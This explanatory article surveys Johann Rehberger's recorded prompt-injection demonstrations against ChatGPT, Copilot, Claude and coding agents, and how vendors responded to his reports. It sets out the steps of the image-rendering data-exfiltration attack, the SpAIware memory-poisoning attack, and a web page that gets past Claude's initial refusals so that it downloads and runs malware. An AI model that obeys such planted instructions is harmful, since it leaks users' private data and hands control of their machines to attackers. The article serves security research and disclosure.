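# Johann Rehberger's video demonstrations of AI exploits

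## Who Rehberger is and what the videos record

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who looks for ways to attack AI products and publishes what he finds, often with a short screen recording of the attack working. His targets have included ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A typical recording starts with an ordinary request, such as a user asking a chatbot about a document, and ends with the user's private data on a server that Rehberger controls. The companies have fixed many of the flaws. Rehberger normally reports a flaw privately before he publishes anything about it, so it is harder to establish how much the recordings contributed to the fixes.

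Rehberger works in red teaming, which means attacking an organization's systems, with its permission, to find their weaknesses. According to his *Speaker Profile* for the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, he has more than twenty years of experience in this and related work. He set up a red team inside Azure Data, part of Microsoft's cloud business, and later built one at Uber. By 2025 he was Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts. He has also taught ethical hacking at the University of Washington, written a book on red-team strategy, and contributed to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

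Rehberger writes the blog *Embrace The Red* under the name wunderwuzzi. Its posts go back to December 2018, and its motto is "Learn the hacks, stop the attacks." The early posts are about stolen browser cookies, phishing and passwords. Machine learning became a regular subject in September 2020, and that November, before ChatGPT was released, Rehberger posted a video about building and then breaking a machine-learning system.

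### Prompt injection and the image-rendering leak

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the app sends the model the request and the page's contents in a single prompt. The model has no dependable way to distinguish the user's instructions from text that is only there to be read. If the page is a restaurant review, for example, its author might add a line asking for a joke at the end of any summary, in lettering too faint for a person to notice. The user then gets a summary that ends with a joke. This is called prompt injection, and it happens when the model follows, as an instruction, text that it should only have processed.

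The restaurant review is also a case of indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from third-party content rather than from the user. Rehberger's slides *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS* (2023) sort the threats to chatbots by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the page, document or email. Rehberger cited *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) for the idea, which that paper had described in February.

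Nobody has found a complete cure for prompt injection, and Rehberger warned in his 2023 slides that there might never be one. In August 2026 it still topped the list of risks to LLM applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). Incidents have been limited, so much of the case for taking the problem seriously rests on demonstrations of what an attacker could do, and Rehberger has supplied a good number of them.

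A joke harms nobody. Data exfiltration, which means sending a user's private data to a server that the attacker controls, plainly can. The route that dominates Rehberger's early recordings is the image-rendering leak, which he explained in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post about the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. In general terms it works like this:

1. The attacker places instructions on a web page. A user comment or an advertisement is enough, so the attacker does not need to own the site.
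2. The user opens the page and starts talking to the chatbot about it. The model reads the attacker's text along with everything else.
3. Following that text, the model gathers private data within its reach, such as the conversation so far, and writes a reference to an image. The image's address points to the attacker's server, and the private data forms part of the address.
4. The app tries to display the image, as it would any other. The user's browser requests the address automatically, without a click.
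5. The attacker's server logs the request, and the log now contains the data. No picture needs to exist.

Browsers load images in this way all the time, so the last two steps look like normal traffic. The danger comes from an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 post about Microsoft Copilot, Rehberger called this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term he borrowed from the programmer Simon Willison. Copilot has the first two capabilities by design because it reads people's email and shared files. Rehberger argued that outside communication is the only part a vendor can realistically control, and that most protections focus on it for that reason.

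After Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in June 2023, Rehberger retested it and found that the browser would now load images from only a few trusted addresses, though he said he did not know the full details of the fix. Such a change stops data from leaving by that route, but the model can still follow planted text, and the same weakness can return when a vendor adds a feature that opens another route.

### Reporting a flaw, and where a video comes in

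Rehberger, like most security researchers, practises coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The vendor first triages the report, deciding whether it describes a security vulnerability and how serious it is. Some reports are closed at this stage. Rehberger reported the image-rendering leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in April 2023, and OpenAI triaged it as "won't fix". He recounted this in the Embrace The Red post *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, which introduced a video covering several vendors.

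Rehberger publishes partly to put pressure on vendors. On the website for Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), a series of near-daily posts that August, he wrote that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws. He also meant to publicize cases where vendors were unresponsive, "to encourage accountability and timely action", and he called for faster triage and repairs across the industry.

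A video can be attached to the private vulnerability report as a proof of concept, a working but harmless example showing that someone can exploit the vulnerability. It can also appear later in the public blog post, or by itself on YouTube and on X, where Rehberger uses the name wunderwuzzi23. Videos can also be shown in talks. In *SpAIware & More* (2025), a webinar announcement, the security-conference organizer Black Hat promised "real-world demonstrations" against half a dozen products.

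There is plenty of public evidence about Rehberger's blog posts and talks, but little about his private reports. His timelines usually give the dates of reports and fixes without listing what he attached. One of the fuller timelines covers the main Copilot leak. Rehberger reported it to Microsoft on October 16, 2025, and Microsoft confirmed on November 12 that it could reproduce the problem. A week later he sent a full proof of concept for a version in which the leak persisted across conversations. Microsoft paid a bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw, in December and completed the fix on March 5, 2026. It is unclear whether the November proof of concept included a recording. Microsoft had already reproduced the basic leak, so the proof of concept cannot be what convinced the company that the leak was real, though it could still have affected how seriously Microsoft took it.

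### What a post contains

Rehberger usually publishes a recording with a written account, screenshots, the disclosure history and some advice. His 2023 post on Bing Chat already had most of these. In it, he said the video was worth more than a thousand words, and he included the key frames for people without time to watch. He designed the attack so that the planted text takes over the chatbot immediately but the leak comes a couple of exchanges later, to show that the attacker controls the conversation after the takeover. The video shows this delay, which is difficult to convey in a single screenshot.

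A video in the Copilot post contains three end-to-end demonstrations, each showing the whole attack from the user's ordinary action to the harm. They cover the desktop version of Word, the online version, and Excel. In the Word example, the user opens a malicious document that somebody has shared and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then searches the user's mailbox for a particular email, and the email's contents arrive at Rehberger's server. Rehberger repeated the sequence in screenshots for readers who dislike videos.

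How much of an attack Rehberger prints depends partly on whether the vendor has fixed it. The Bing Chat post, published after the fix, includes the full malicious text. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, from August 2025, leaves that text out because Rehberger had repeatedly asked OpenAI about a fix and had received no update before publishing. Its video showed the public that the attack worked but did not give them the means to repeat it. The video also showed the attack arriving through a PDF file, whereas the screenshots used a web page.

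The advice in Rehberger's posts varies more than the rest of their content. In the ChatGPT post, he addressed his recommendations to OpenAI, and the post gives ordinary users little to act on beyond the warning itself. In other posts, he addresses people running AI tools at home or in a company. Not every post has a video. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, the index to the Month of AI Bugs, has video links for 18 of its 29 entries.

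Recordings are especially useful in this field because vendors constantly change their products, sometimes without announcing it, and the attacks stop working. A video is then the best remaining evidence for an outsider that the attack ever worked. A few weeks before his 2026 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in Singapore, Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot and found that Copilot now blocked the malicious file every time. Microsoft told him that its staff had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could.

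Each video is evidence of one successful run in a setting that Rehberger prepared, and a viewer cannot tell from it how many attempts failed. The written account sometimes includes that information. It can also differ from the video in small ways. Rehberger noted that the video of one Copilot attack used slightly different planted instructions from those in his written account, with the same result.

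Recorded proofs of concept like Rehberger's are common in security research. mbgsec's *Recent Posts*, on the researcher Michael Bargury's blog, includes a 2025 video in which a hijacked ChatGPT searches a user's Google Drive for access keys and sends them to the attacker. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) relays a description of the poisoned document used in that attack. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) came out in March with three videos, one of which shows a fake "personal doctor" chatbot leaking a patient's name and medical assessment. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, so a fix that accompanies a persuasive video wasn't necessarily prompted by it.

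### The practice from 2023 to 2026

Rehberger's first demonstrations against chatbots resembled the restaurant review above. In May 2023 he published an introductory video on prompt injection and, four days later, Embrace The Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. In that proof of concept, he put instructions at the end of a video's transcript, and when ChatGPT read them it began telling jokes in character as a genie. Later that month, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, he called such examples, his own and other people's, "mostly amusing and harmless" and wrote that their purpose had been to raise awareness. The post then described an attack that reached private data through a ChatGPT plugin, an add-on connecting the chatbot to an outside service. The account of the Bing Chat leak followed soon after.

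By 2024 the attacks in the demonstrations did longer-lasting and more extensive harm. One planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Another, in October, targeted an early version of Claude that could operate a computer. Willison's *19 posts tagged "johann-rehberger"*, a running record of Rehberger's work, describes how a web page with one plain request got Claude to download and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Willison called it "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". He also noted that Anthropic's own documentation had warned of the risk shown in the recording.

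Since then, the main subject has been AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing, running commands or editing files as well as answering questions. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, from March 2026, includes a video walkthrough with a live demonstration in which several hijacked agents report to a central server and follow its instructions, which are written in ordinary language. Rehberger did not release the tool. His written notes include the failures. One agent detected the tampering while summarizing its notes for the day, another stopped following commands after a while, and some carried out only part of what he asked. He advised readers to run such agents on a separate machine and to keep most of their personal information away from the agents.

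The Copilot post followed Rehberger's talk in Singapore. In late August 2026 he published an attack on the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and put the attack's success rate at 80 percent.

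## What a video shows: the 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024 OpenAI closed a report from Rehberger about ChatGPT's memory. In September it blocked part of a more serious attack he had built on the same weakness. Rehberger published recordings from different stages of this work and a dated history of his reports, so readers can compare what the videos show with what he told OpenAI and what it changed.

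Memory lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions liking cookies, ChatGPT can save a note about it, and the app adds the saved notes to the prompt in later conversations. OpenAI introduced the feature in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The feature was on by default.

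### False memories from a document and an image

In his May 2024 post *ChatGPT* on Embrace the Red, Rehberger tried to write to ChatGPT's memory using third-party text in a Google Doc, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked, and he published a recording of each.

For the first recording, Rehberger hid instructions inside a Google Doc. When the user refers to the document in a conversation, ChatGPT saves the false memories the instructions describe. The post's screenshots show a simpler version, in which ChatGPT saved every bullet point in the document as a memory and used those memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could plant dozens of memories at once, or delete all the real ones. The user's main warning was a "Memory updated" notice at the top of ChatGPT's reply. Rehberger later pointed out in *Trust No AI* (2024) that OpenAI had decided not to make users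 confirm a new memory before ChatGPT saved it.

The attack was harder to carry out through a web page. ChatGPT fetched the page but did not save anything to memory, and Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had quietly added some protection to browsing. He found two ways around it, but neither was reliable.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that an attacker could tamper with data in the user's profile and thereby affect all the user's future conversations. He considered letting untrusted text add or delete memories a security vulnerability that had "nothing to do with 'model safety'". He also asked why OpenAI had protected browsing but not documents or images.

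OpenAI has not made its reasoning public, and Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand it. A plausible argument for the decision is that a false memory alone only changes what ChatGPT writes, and chatbots write false things even without an attacker. But the attack let an outsider alter someone else's data, which is the usual test for a security problem.

### The SpAIware recording

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI an end-to-end demonstration that combined the planted memory with the image-rendering leak, which made the problem much harder to treat as a question of model behaviour. OpenAI had partly closed the leak in December 2023 by having ChatGPT check whether an image's address was safe to load, but only the web version made the check. Rehberger had warned at the time that the iPhone app was still vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without the check.

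A planted memory can hold an instruction as easily as a false fact. Rehberger used one to tell ChatGPT to leak everything from then on, and he named the attack SpAIware. Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* includes the recording, made with the Mac app.

In the video, the attack begins when the user has ChatGPT open an untrusted web page. Instructions on the page cause ChatGPT to store a memory. With each later exchange, the app requests an image from Rehberger's server and sends the user's message and ChatGPT's reply with the request. The user then starts a new chat. The malicious page isn't involved in this one, but the leak continues because the app supplies the stored memory again. TechSpot's *ChatGPT vulnerability allows hackers to record your sessions indefinitely* noted that Rehberger also uses the video to show users how to check for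 suspicious memories and delete them.

Rehberger published two versions of the video. In the earlier one, which he put in an appendix, the image is visible in the chat. This makes the attack easier to follow, because something odd appears on the victim's screen when data leaves. In the main video he hid the image. That is closer to a real attack, in which the victim would see nothing unusual and the leak would be visible only on the server. He kept the images visible in his screenshots for clarity and advised readers to watch the video to understand the whole attack.

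Rehberger's timeline describes his June report to OpenAI as a demonstration "as seen in the video". He cannot have sent the main video in June, because it uses replacement text that he found after the original malicious text stopped working in July. The version in the appendix is a more likely match, though Rehberger does not say which version he sent, or whether he sent a video file at all.

### What OpenAI fixed

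OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, in September 2024. Rehberger disclosed the attack on September 20 at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference in Canada. By then OpenAI had had the demonstration for about three months, and publicity for the complete attack cannot have caused the fix. The public already knew part of the attack, because Rehberger had described the false memories in May but held back their combination with data exfiltration.

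Rehberger's May report did not lead to a fix, but his June report did. The June report included a private demonstration of the attack from end to end, which may well have made the difference. However, it also described a worse problem, because the user's conversations were now reaching a stranger, and OpenAI could draw on a check that its web version already used. The dates therefore don't show how much the demonstration itself mattered.

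The fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but a web page or document could still write to the memory, as Rehberger noted in the post. He advised users to update the app and review their memories regularly. They could also turn memory off or use temporary chats, which do not draw on it.

### The memory problem since the fix

An attacker who can still plant a memory needs only another way to get data out. Rehberger reported one to OpenAI in October 2024, a month after the fix. When he published it on Embrace The Red in August 2025, he warned that the danger had grown because an attacker could now reach the user's past chats as well as future ones.

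In December 2024 the security company Tenable told OpenAI that an attacker could also plant memories through the comment section of an ordinary website. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists six unanswered requests for an update between January and March 2025 and describes the flaw as unpatched. SecurityWeek later reported that OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws Tenable found, but that some of the methods still worked against GPT-5.

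OpenAI tried to separate the memory from riskier features. By September 2025, ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's links from memory. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, reports a way around these restrictions. After the user shared a malicious file once, ChatGPT leaked data in new chats too. OpenAI fixed this on December 16, 2025. Radware also tampered with a stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice as a result. That harm did not require any data to leave ChatGPT, which supports Rehberger's side of the 2024 argument.

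OpenAI's most visible measure in 2026 again focuses on stopping data from leaving ChatGPT. In February the company announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's contact with the web and outside services, and in June it began offering the setting to personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT may stop displaying images in its replies, for example. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting does not change memory or keep malicious instructions out of the material ChatGPT reads. Focusing on outgoing data is defensible while prompt injection has no cure, but it does not address false memories.

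ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* reported that on June 4, 2026 OpenAI announced a version that updates itself automatically and gives the user a summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can also draw on stored files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. A user who follows Rehberger's advice and finds nothing suspicious in the summary can therefore be less sure that the memory is clean than one who checked the old list of individual memories, which OpenAI still offers to some accounts.

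The problem, which researchers now call memory poisoning, extends beyond ChatGPT. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines it in AI assistants more generally. As *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) summarizes that work, a document or web page causes an assistant to store an invented fact about the user, which resurfaces later. This research shows that closing the image route in 2024 left the larger weakness in place, though it doesn't establish that Rehberger's original document and image would still work on ChatGPT today.

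### What a recording adds to text and screenshots

Rehberger's post has screenshots of the main stages of the attack. A careful reader can work out from them what happened, but has to trust that each stage led to the next. The recording shows the memory appearing after ChatGPT opens the page, and the messages reaching the server as the user sends them.

The new chat benefits most from being shown on video. David Kasabji of the technology company Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that ChatGPT-style assistants may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. A video a few minutes long can't show weeks passing, but it can show the leak continuing after the user leaves one conversation and starts another, so a viewer can infer that it could also continue weeks later.

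A recording also clearly shows how little the victim does. The user has ChatGPT look at a page and then keeps talking to it, without being asked for a password or shown a warning. Readers of a written account that describes the same steps may still suspect that it leaves out a careless one.

The video also shows the attacker's server log. With the image hidden, the victim's screen shows an ordinary conversation, and the log alone is just a list of requests. The viewer has to see both to recognize a theft. Rehberger's screenshots also include both, but one at a time, so the reader has to match the messages to the log.

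### Watching an agent operate a computer

In Rehberger's October 2024 demonstration against Claude, by contrast, the attack is visible on the victim's screen. A few days earlier, Anthropic had released Computer Use, which let Claude operate a desktop computer by taking screenshots and running commands. In Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs*, Rehberger tried to use a web page to make Claude install a program that would give him control of the machine.

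His first attempts failed because Claude objected to the untrusted address and to some of the commands, but a plainer request worked. Claude clicked the link and downloaded the program, but could not find it in the downloads folder. It searched for the file, changed the permissions so that it could run, and started it. Rehberger's server then showed a new machine under his control.

Rehberger had not scripted the search for the missing file. Claude solved the problem as a useful assistant should, but its work now served the attacker. This is easier to understand on screen than in a list of commands. Hackaday's *Prompt Injection Tricks AI Into Downloading And Executing Malware* (2025) urged readers to watch the attack "from beginning to end" and compared it to a con artist fooling a person. Despite Anthropic's warning, Willison found it "somewhat jarring" to see how easily Rehberger could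 demonstrate the attack.

Viewers can also disagree about what a recording shows. In *UL NO. 456*, the security writer Daniel Miessler called the Claude Computer Use video a "SUPER cool demo" but doubted that it showed prompt injection, because Computer Use is supposed to follow instructions and the page contained one. The answer depends on whose instructions Claude should follow. A user who sends Claude to a web page has not asked it to obey whatever is written there, so the attack does fit the usual definition. The video can't settle the question, because the disagreement is about what the product is for.

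### How often an attack works

The more serious limit is that one successful run doesn't show how often the attack works. In his May 2024 post, Rehberger wrote that one web-page technique had worked "at least 2-3 times", but not how many times he had tried it. The other had worked a few times, but he acknowledged that it was "flaky". A clean recording of either would have looked as convincing as the recordings of the document and the image.

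Rehberger noted that ChatGPT sometimes used its tools at random, without an attacker, so a single unexpected memory would be weak evidence of an attack. If every bullet point in a document becomes a memory, the evidence is much stronger, because coincidence is very unlikely to produce such a close match. Replication by someone else also helps, and the lawyer Ralph Losey repeated one of Rehberger's earlier attacks.

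Rehberger often gives only a rough idea of how reliable his attacks are. In Embrace the Red's *AI ClickFix*, a 2025 post with a video of another attack on computer-using agents, he wrote that it "repros well", meaning that he could readily repeat it, and that refusals were rare. But for his August 2026 attack on Claude Code, he tested three variants five times each. The success rates were 60 to 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, so the 80 percent in his headline result means four successes in five runs.

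A vendor needs to know how often an attack succeeds to judge whether a new safeguard has helped, and a customer needs to know it to compare two products. A low rate is less reassuring to a potential victim of the memory attack, because an attacker can easily put the same text in front of many people, and each person's ChatGPT has to store the malicious memory only once.

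## How vendors responded to the demonstrations

Most of the vendors that fixed the image-rendering leak in 2023 did so before Rehberger published a video of it working on their products. OpenAI took more than eight months to make even a partial fix, and during that time Rehberger released a video that he said he hoped would change the company's mind.

### The image-rendering leak in 2023

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post from May 2023, credits another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, with finding the leak in ChatGPT in late March, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. Rehberger reported the leak in Bing Chat to Microsoft on April 8 and the one in ChatGPT to OpenAI on April 9. Microsoft told him on June 15 that a fix was in place. OpenAI marked the report "won't fix" and, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*,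 said the behaviour was a feature that it did not plan to address.

Anthropic was faster than either. Rehberger reported the leak in Claude on July 12, and within two weeks Claude was loading images only after the user clicked on them, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Zapier, which makes software for connecting apps, also fixed a flaw he had reported. Google fixed the leak in a Google Cloud tool for developers, although it thought an attack unlikely, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. But it closed a June report about planted instructions in Google Docs as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Google Docs AI Features* that the impact there was probably limited.

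Rehberger then made a compilation video covering Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude. Introducing it on Embrace The Red, he thanked Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier, and hoped the video would inspire OpenAI to "finally" deal with the leak as well. The post is undated, but the thanks must have come after July 26, when Anthropic closed its report. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, about a fix completed on September 13, links to a video on data exfiltration that Rehberger had "put together recently". This is almost certainly the compilation, which would date it to the late summer of 2023.

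OpenAI did not change its position that autumn. In November it began letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe. It asked for the user's email address and password before the game and leaked the answers through a hidden image. He reported it on November 13. OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable" and did not answer two follow-up messages, according to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. Rehberger published that post, with a video, on December 12. The leak still worked a week later, when he demonstrated it live on a consenting victim. The next day he noticed that ChatGPT's web version had started checking the addresses of images.

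Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that the check still let him send out text one character at a time, although only nine of the 36 letters and digits got through. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called the solution "half-baked" and noted that OpenAI could simply have blocked images from outside addresses.

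Rehberger connected the change with his discussions with OpenAI in April and the "many more demos" he had made since. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* also described the fix as following his disclosure. The videos may well have helped, but other explanations are also plausible. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had shown that a fix was practical. The leak was also about to become more dangerous, because OpenAI was preparing a store for GPTs where strangers could offer malicious ones to the public.

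The timing also doesn't show whether either video prompted the fix. The compilation was several months old by December. The tic-tac-toe video is a more likely cause because it came out only eight days before the fix, but that left little time to design and release a new check, and OpenAI may already have been working on one. Rehberger discovered the change by using the product, and at first he wasn't sure OpenAI meant it as a fix.

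In August 2025 Rehberger reported that data could still leak from ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had stopped treating the behaviour as a harmless feature, and its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes leaks through web addresses as a class of attack that OpenAI defends against.

### Two responses that followed publication

Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user uploads, provides the best evidence that publicity can bring a fix. Rehberger showed that one customer's entry in a list could contain instructions that leaked another customer's details. He told Google on December 4, 2023, and Google confirmed the problem but had not fixed it 132 days later, when he published Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, with a video. The NotebookLM team then contacted him directly and released a fix by April 19, 2024, less than a week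 after publication.

It is hard to believe that this was a coincidence after more than four months without a fix. Publication seems to have made Google treat the flaw as urgent, but it is less clear how much the video contributed. The post also contained screenshots, the text of the attack and a document that anyone could use to repeat it, and any of these could have alarmed Google. The company had also accepted months earlier that the flaw was real, so it did not need a recording to persuade it.

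In October 2025, a triage decision on a flaw Rehberger had found in Claude changed after he published it. By then Claude could run code that connected to a short list of approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. Rehberger found that a malicious document could make Claude upload the user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The attack worked on his first attempt, which he had not recorded, but Claude then refused to cooperate for some time before he found a version he could film. He reported the flaw on October 25. An hour later, a reply said it was out of scope because it was a model safety issue. OpenAI had given the same reason for closing his first report about ChatGPT's memory.

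Rehberger published *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red with a narrated video. Anthropic had closed his report, but on October 30 it confirmed that such flaws were in scope after all and blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek also reported that the reversal came after publication. Rehberger might have got the same result by appealing privately, but five days is fast for reversing a closed report.

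Correcting the triage decision did not close the leak. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack through the same approved address in Claude Cowork, a version of Claude that works with files on the user's computer.

| Product | Reported | First decision | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | April 8, 2023 | Accepted | After the fix | Fixed by June 15, 2023 |
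| ChatGPT (image leak) | April 9, 2023 | "Won't fix" | May 2023 | Partial fix around December 20, 2023 |
| Claude (image leak) | July 12, 2023 | Accepted | After the fix | Fixed by July 26, 2023 |
| Azure AI Playground | July 24, 2023 | Accepted | After the fix | Fixed by September 13, 2023 |
| NotebookLM | December 4, 2023 | Accepted | April 2024 | Fixed by April 19, 2024 |
| Claude (file upload) | October 25, 2025 | Out of scope | October 2025 | Decision reversed October 30, 2025 |

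In three of the four cases where the vendor accepted Rehberger's report, it fixed the flaw within about ten weeks, before he published anything about that product. Publicity is therefore most likely to have mattered when a report had stalled or the vendor had rejected it. However, Rehberger chose which cases to write about, so these may not be typical of his reports.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger put public pressure on unresponsive vendors on a larger scale with the Month of AI Bugs in August 2025. Most of the entries were attacks on coding agents, which write and run software for their users. The format dates to July 2006, when the security researcher H. D. Moore published a browser flaw every day in the Month of Browser Bugs. Others soon copied the idea for operating systems and Apple products. Rehberger's disclosure notes describe private reports and deadlines, whereas some of the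 earlier projects gave vendors no warning.

Rehberger writes in his conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) that vendors' responses "varied", from rapid fixes to delayed fixes or none at all. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 entries and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days.

Rehberger's index has no column for fixes, but the titles and openings of some entries mention them. Three entries on Amp, a coding agent, have "Fixed" in their full titles, and two of these have videos. The Claude Code entry also has a video. It opens with an explanation that Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June, about two months before the entry was published, according to a repost of Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. That makes three identifiable fixes among the 18 entries with a video and one among the 11 without. The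 actual totals must be higher, since Rehberger counted many of the flaws as fixed.

These figures provide no evidence that videos helped. With one fewer fix among the entries with videos, the two rates would be almost identical. The two groups also cover different products. All three entries on Amazon's Q Developer have videos, while none of the three on Google's agent Jules or the three on an agent called Devin do. Comparing the groups therefore largely means comparing vendors. Rehberger may also have been more inclined to film serious flaws, which vendors have more reason to fix.

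Amp's three flaws allow a slightly fairer comparison because they involve the same vendor. Amp fixed all three, including the one without a video. Three cases are very few, but they are consistent with the idea that a vendor's willingness to act matters more than whether a recording exists. The fixes came before publication, so the public videos could not have caused them, though a recording sent privately with the report could have.

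### Why vendors leave reports unfixed

In December 2024 Rehberger published several flaws in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He had spent weeks answering xAI's questions about prompt injection, how severe the flaws were and how an attacker might use them, but the company closed every report as "Informational". Willison quoted this account and concluded that xAI did not seem to be taking the problem seriously. A day later Willison quoted Rehberger's announcement that Anthropic had fixed a similar weakness, an image leak in Claude's iPhone app.

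Gregory Schwartzman, a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, made a video of an attack on ChatGPT, but it did not get his report accepted. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes how text that a user pasted into ChatGPT could make it reveal a fact about that user, such as an age bracket, through its choice of which web address to open. Schwartzman reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug bounties, and was told that it was not applicable. MITRE told him that it could not give the flaw a number in its public catalogue of vulnerabilities because ChatGPT is a web application that customers don't control. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency said that OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from doing anything.

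This rejection is harder to explain because OpenAI partly fixed the flaw behind Rehberger's 2024 memory attack after a private demonstration. The harm each attack could do may have mattered more to OpenAI than whether there was a recording. Schwartzman's attack extracted one selected fact and required the victim to paste in the attacker's text, whereas Rehberger's leaked whole conversations as they happened.

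Another explanation is that some fixes would make the tools much less useful. Willison thought this was true of most of the unfixed flaws in the Month of AI Bugs. "Some of these systems are simply insecure as designed," he wrote. The Claude Code flaw depended on a short list of commands that the agent could run without asking the user, and a vendor can remove commands from such a list without much loss. But Devin is supposed to run commands and browse the web by itself, and Rehberger found that it had no protection against planted instructions to do so. Its maker could require the user's approval for each command, but customers pay for an agent so that they don't have to supervise every step.

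When Rehberger and others attacked Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, Google already listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix, so researchers could not earn a reward for reporting it.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Rehberger has mostly dealt with companies that provide models, and only 8 percent of those lacked a channel. Even these companies' written rules on AI are recent. Policies rarely mentioned AI before 2023, the year of OpenAI's "won't fix", and at least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024. This general change may partly explain why vendors later accepted reports like Rehberger's.

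The policies also suggest where a demonstration can help. Of the vendors that explained why they excluded certain AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, which an end-to-end demonstration addresses directly. Five cited flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently. A demonstration helps less with these, because the vendor has to be able to repeat the attack. Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and two said they could not patch the problem. A recording doesn't answer either of those objections, because the vendor already agrees about what it shows.

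Vendors with good policies can still make bad decisions about individual reports. Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic among the nine vendors most supportive of AI vulnerability reports, but Rehberger's 2025 report about Claude was rejected as out of scope within an hour.

### Publishing unfixed flaws

When a vendor has rejected a report or missed the deadline, Rehberger usually publishes. His main justification is that users should know about a product's risks, and several of the August 2025 posts say that publication lets users protect themselves and make informed decisions. He also worries about what happens if nobody publishes. In a December 2025 essay that Willison discussed, he argued that companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for good security and gradually lower their guard. A public demonstration shows that an attack is possible before it harms anyone.

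One objection to publishing exploits is that attackers read the posts too. This is more worrying than usual with prompt injection because the attack is often a few sentences of ordinary language, which a person with no technical training can copy. If the vendor cannot fix the flaw without severely limiting the product, publication may expose users indefinitely. Rehberger published the Claude exploit within five days of reporting it, after Anthropic rejected his report, a decision it later called a mistake. Had he waited, Anthropic might have corrected that mistake before attackers knew about the flaw, but it might equally have left the report closed.

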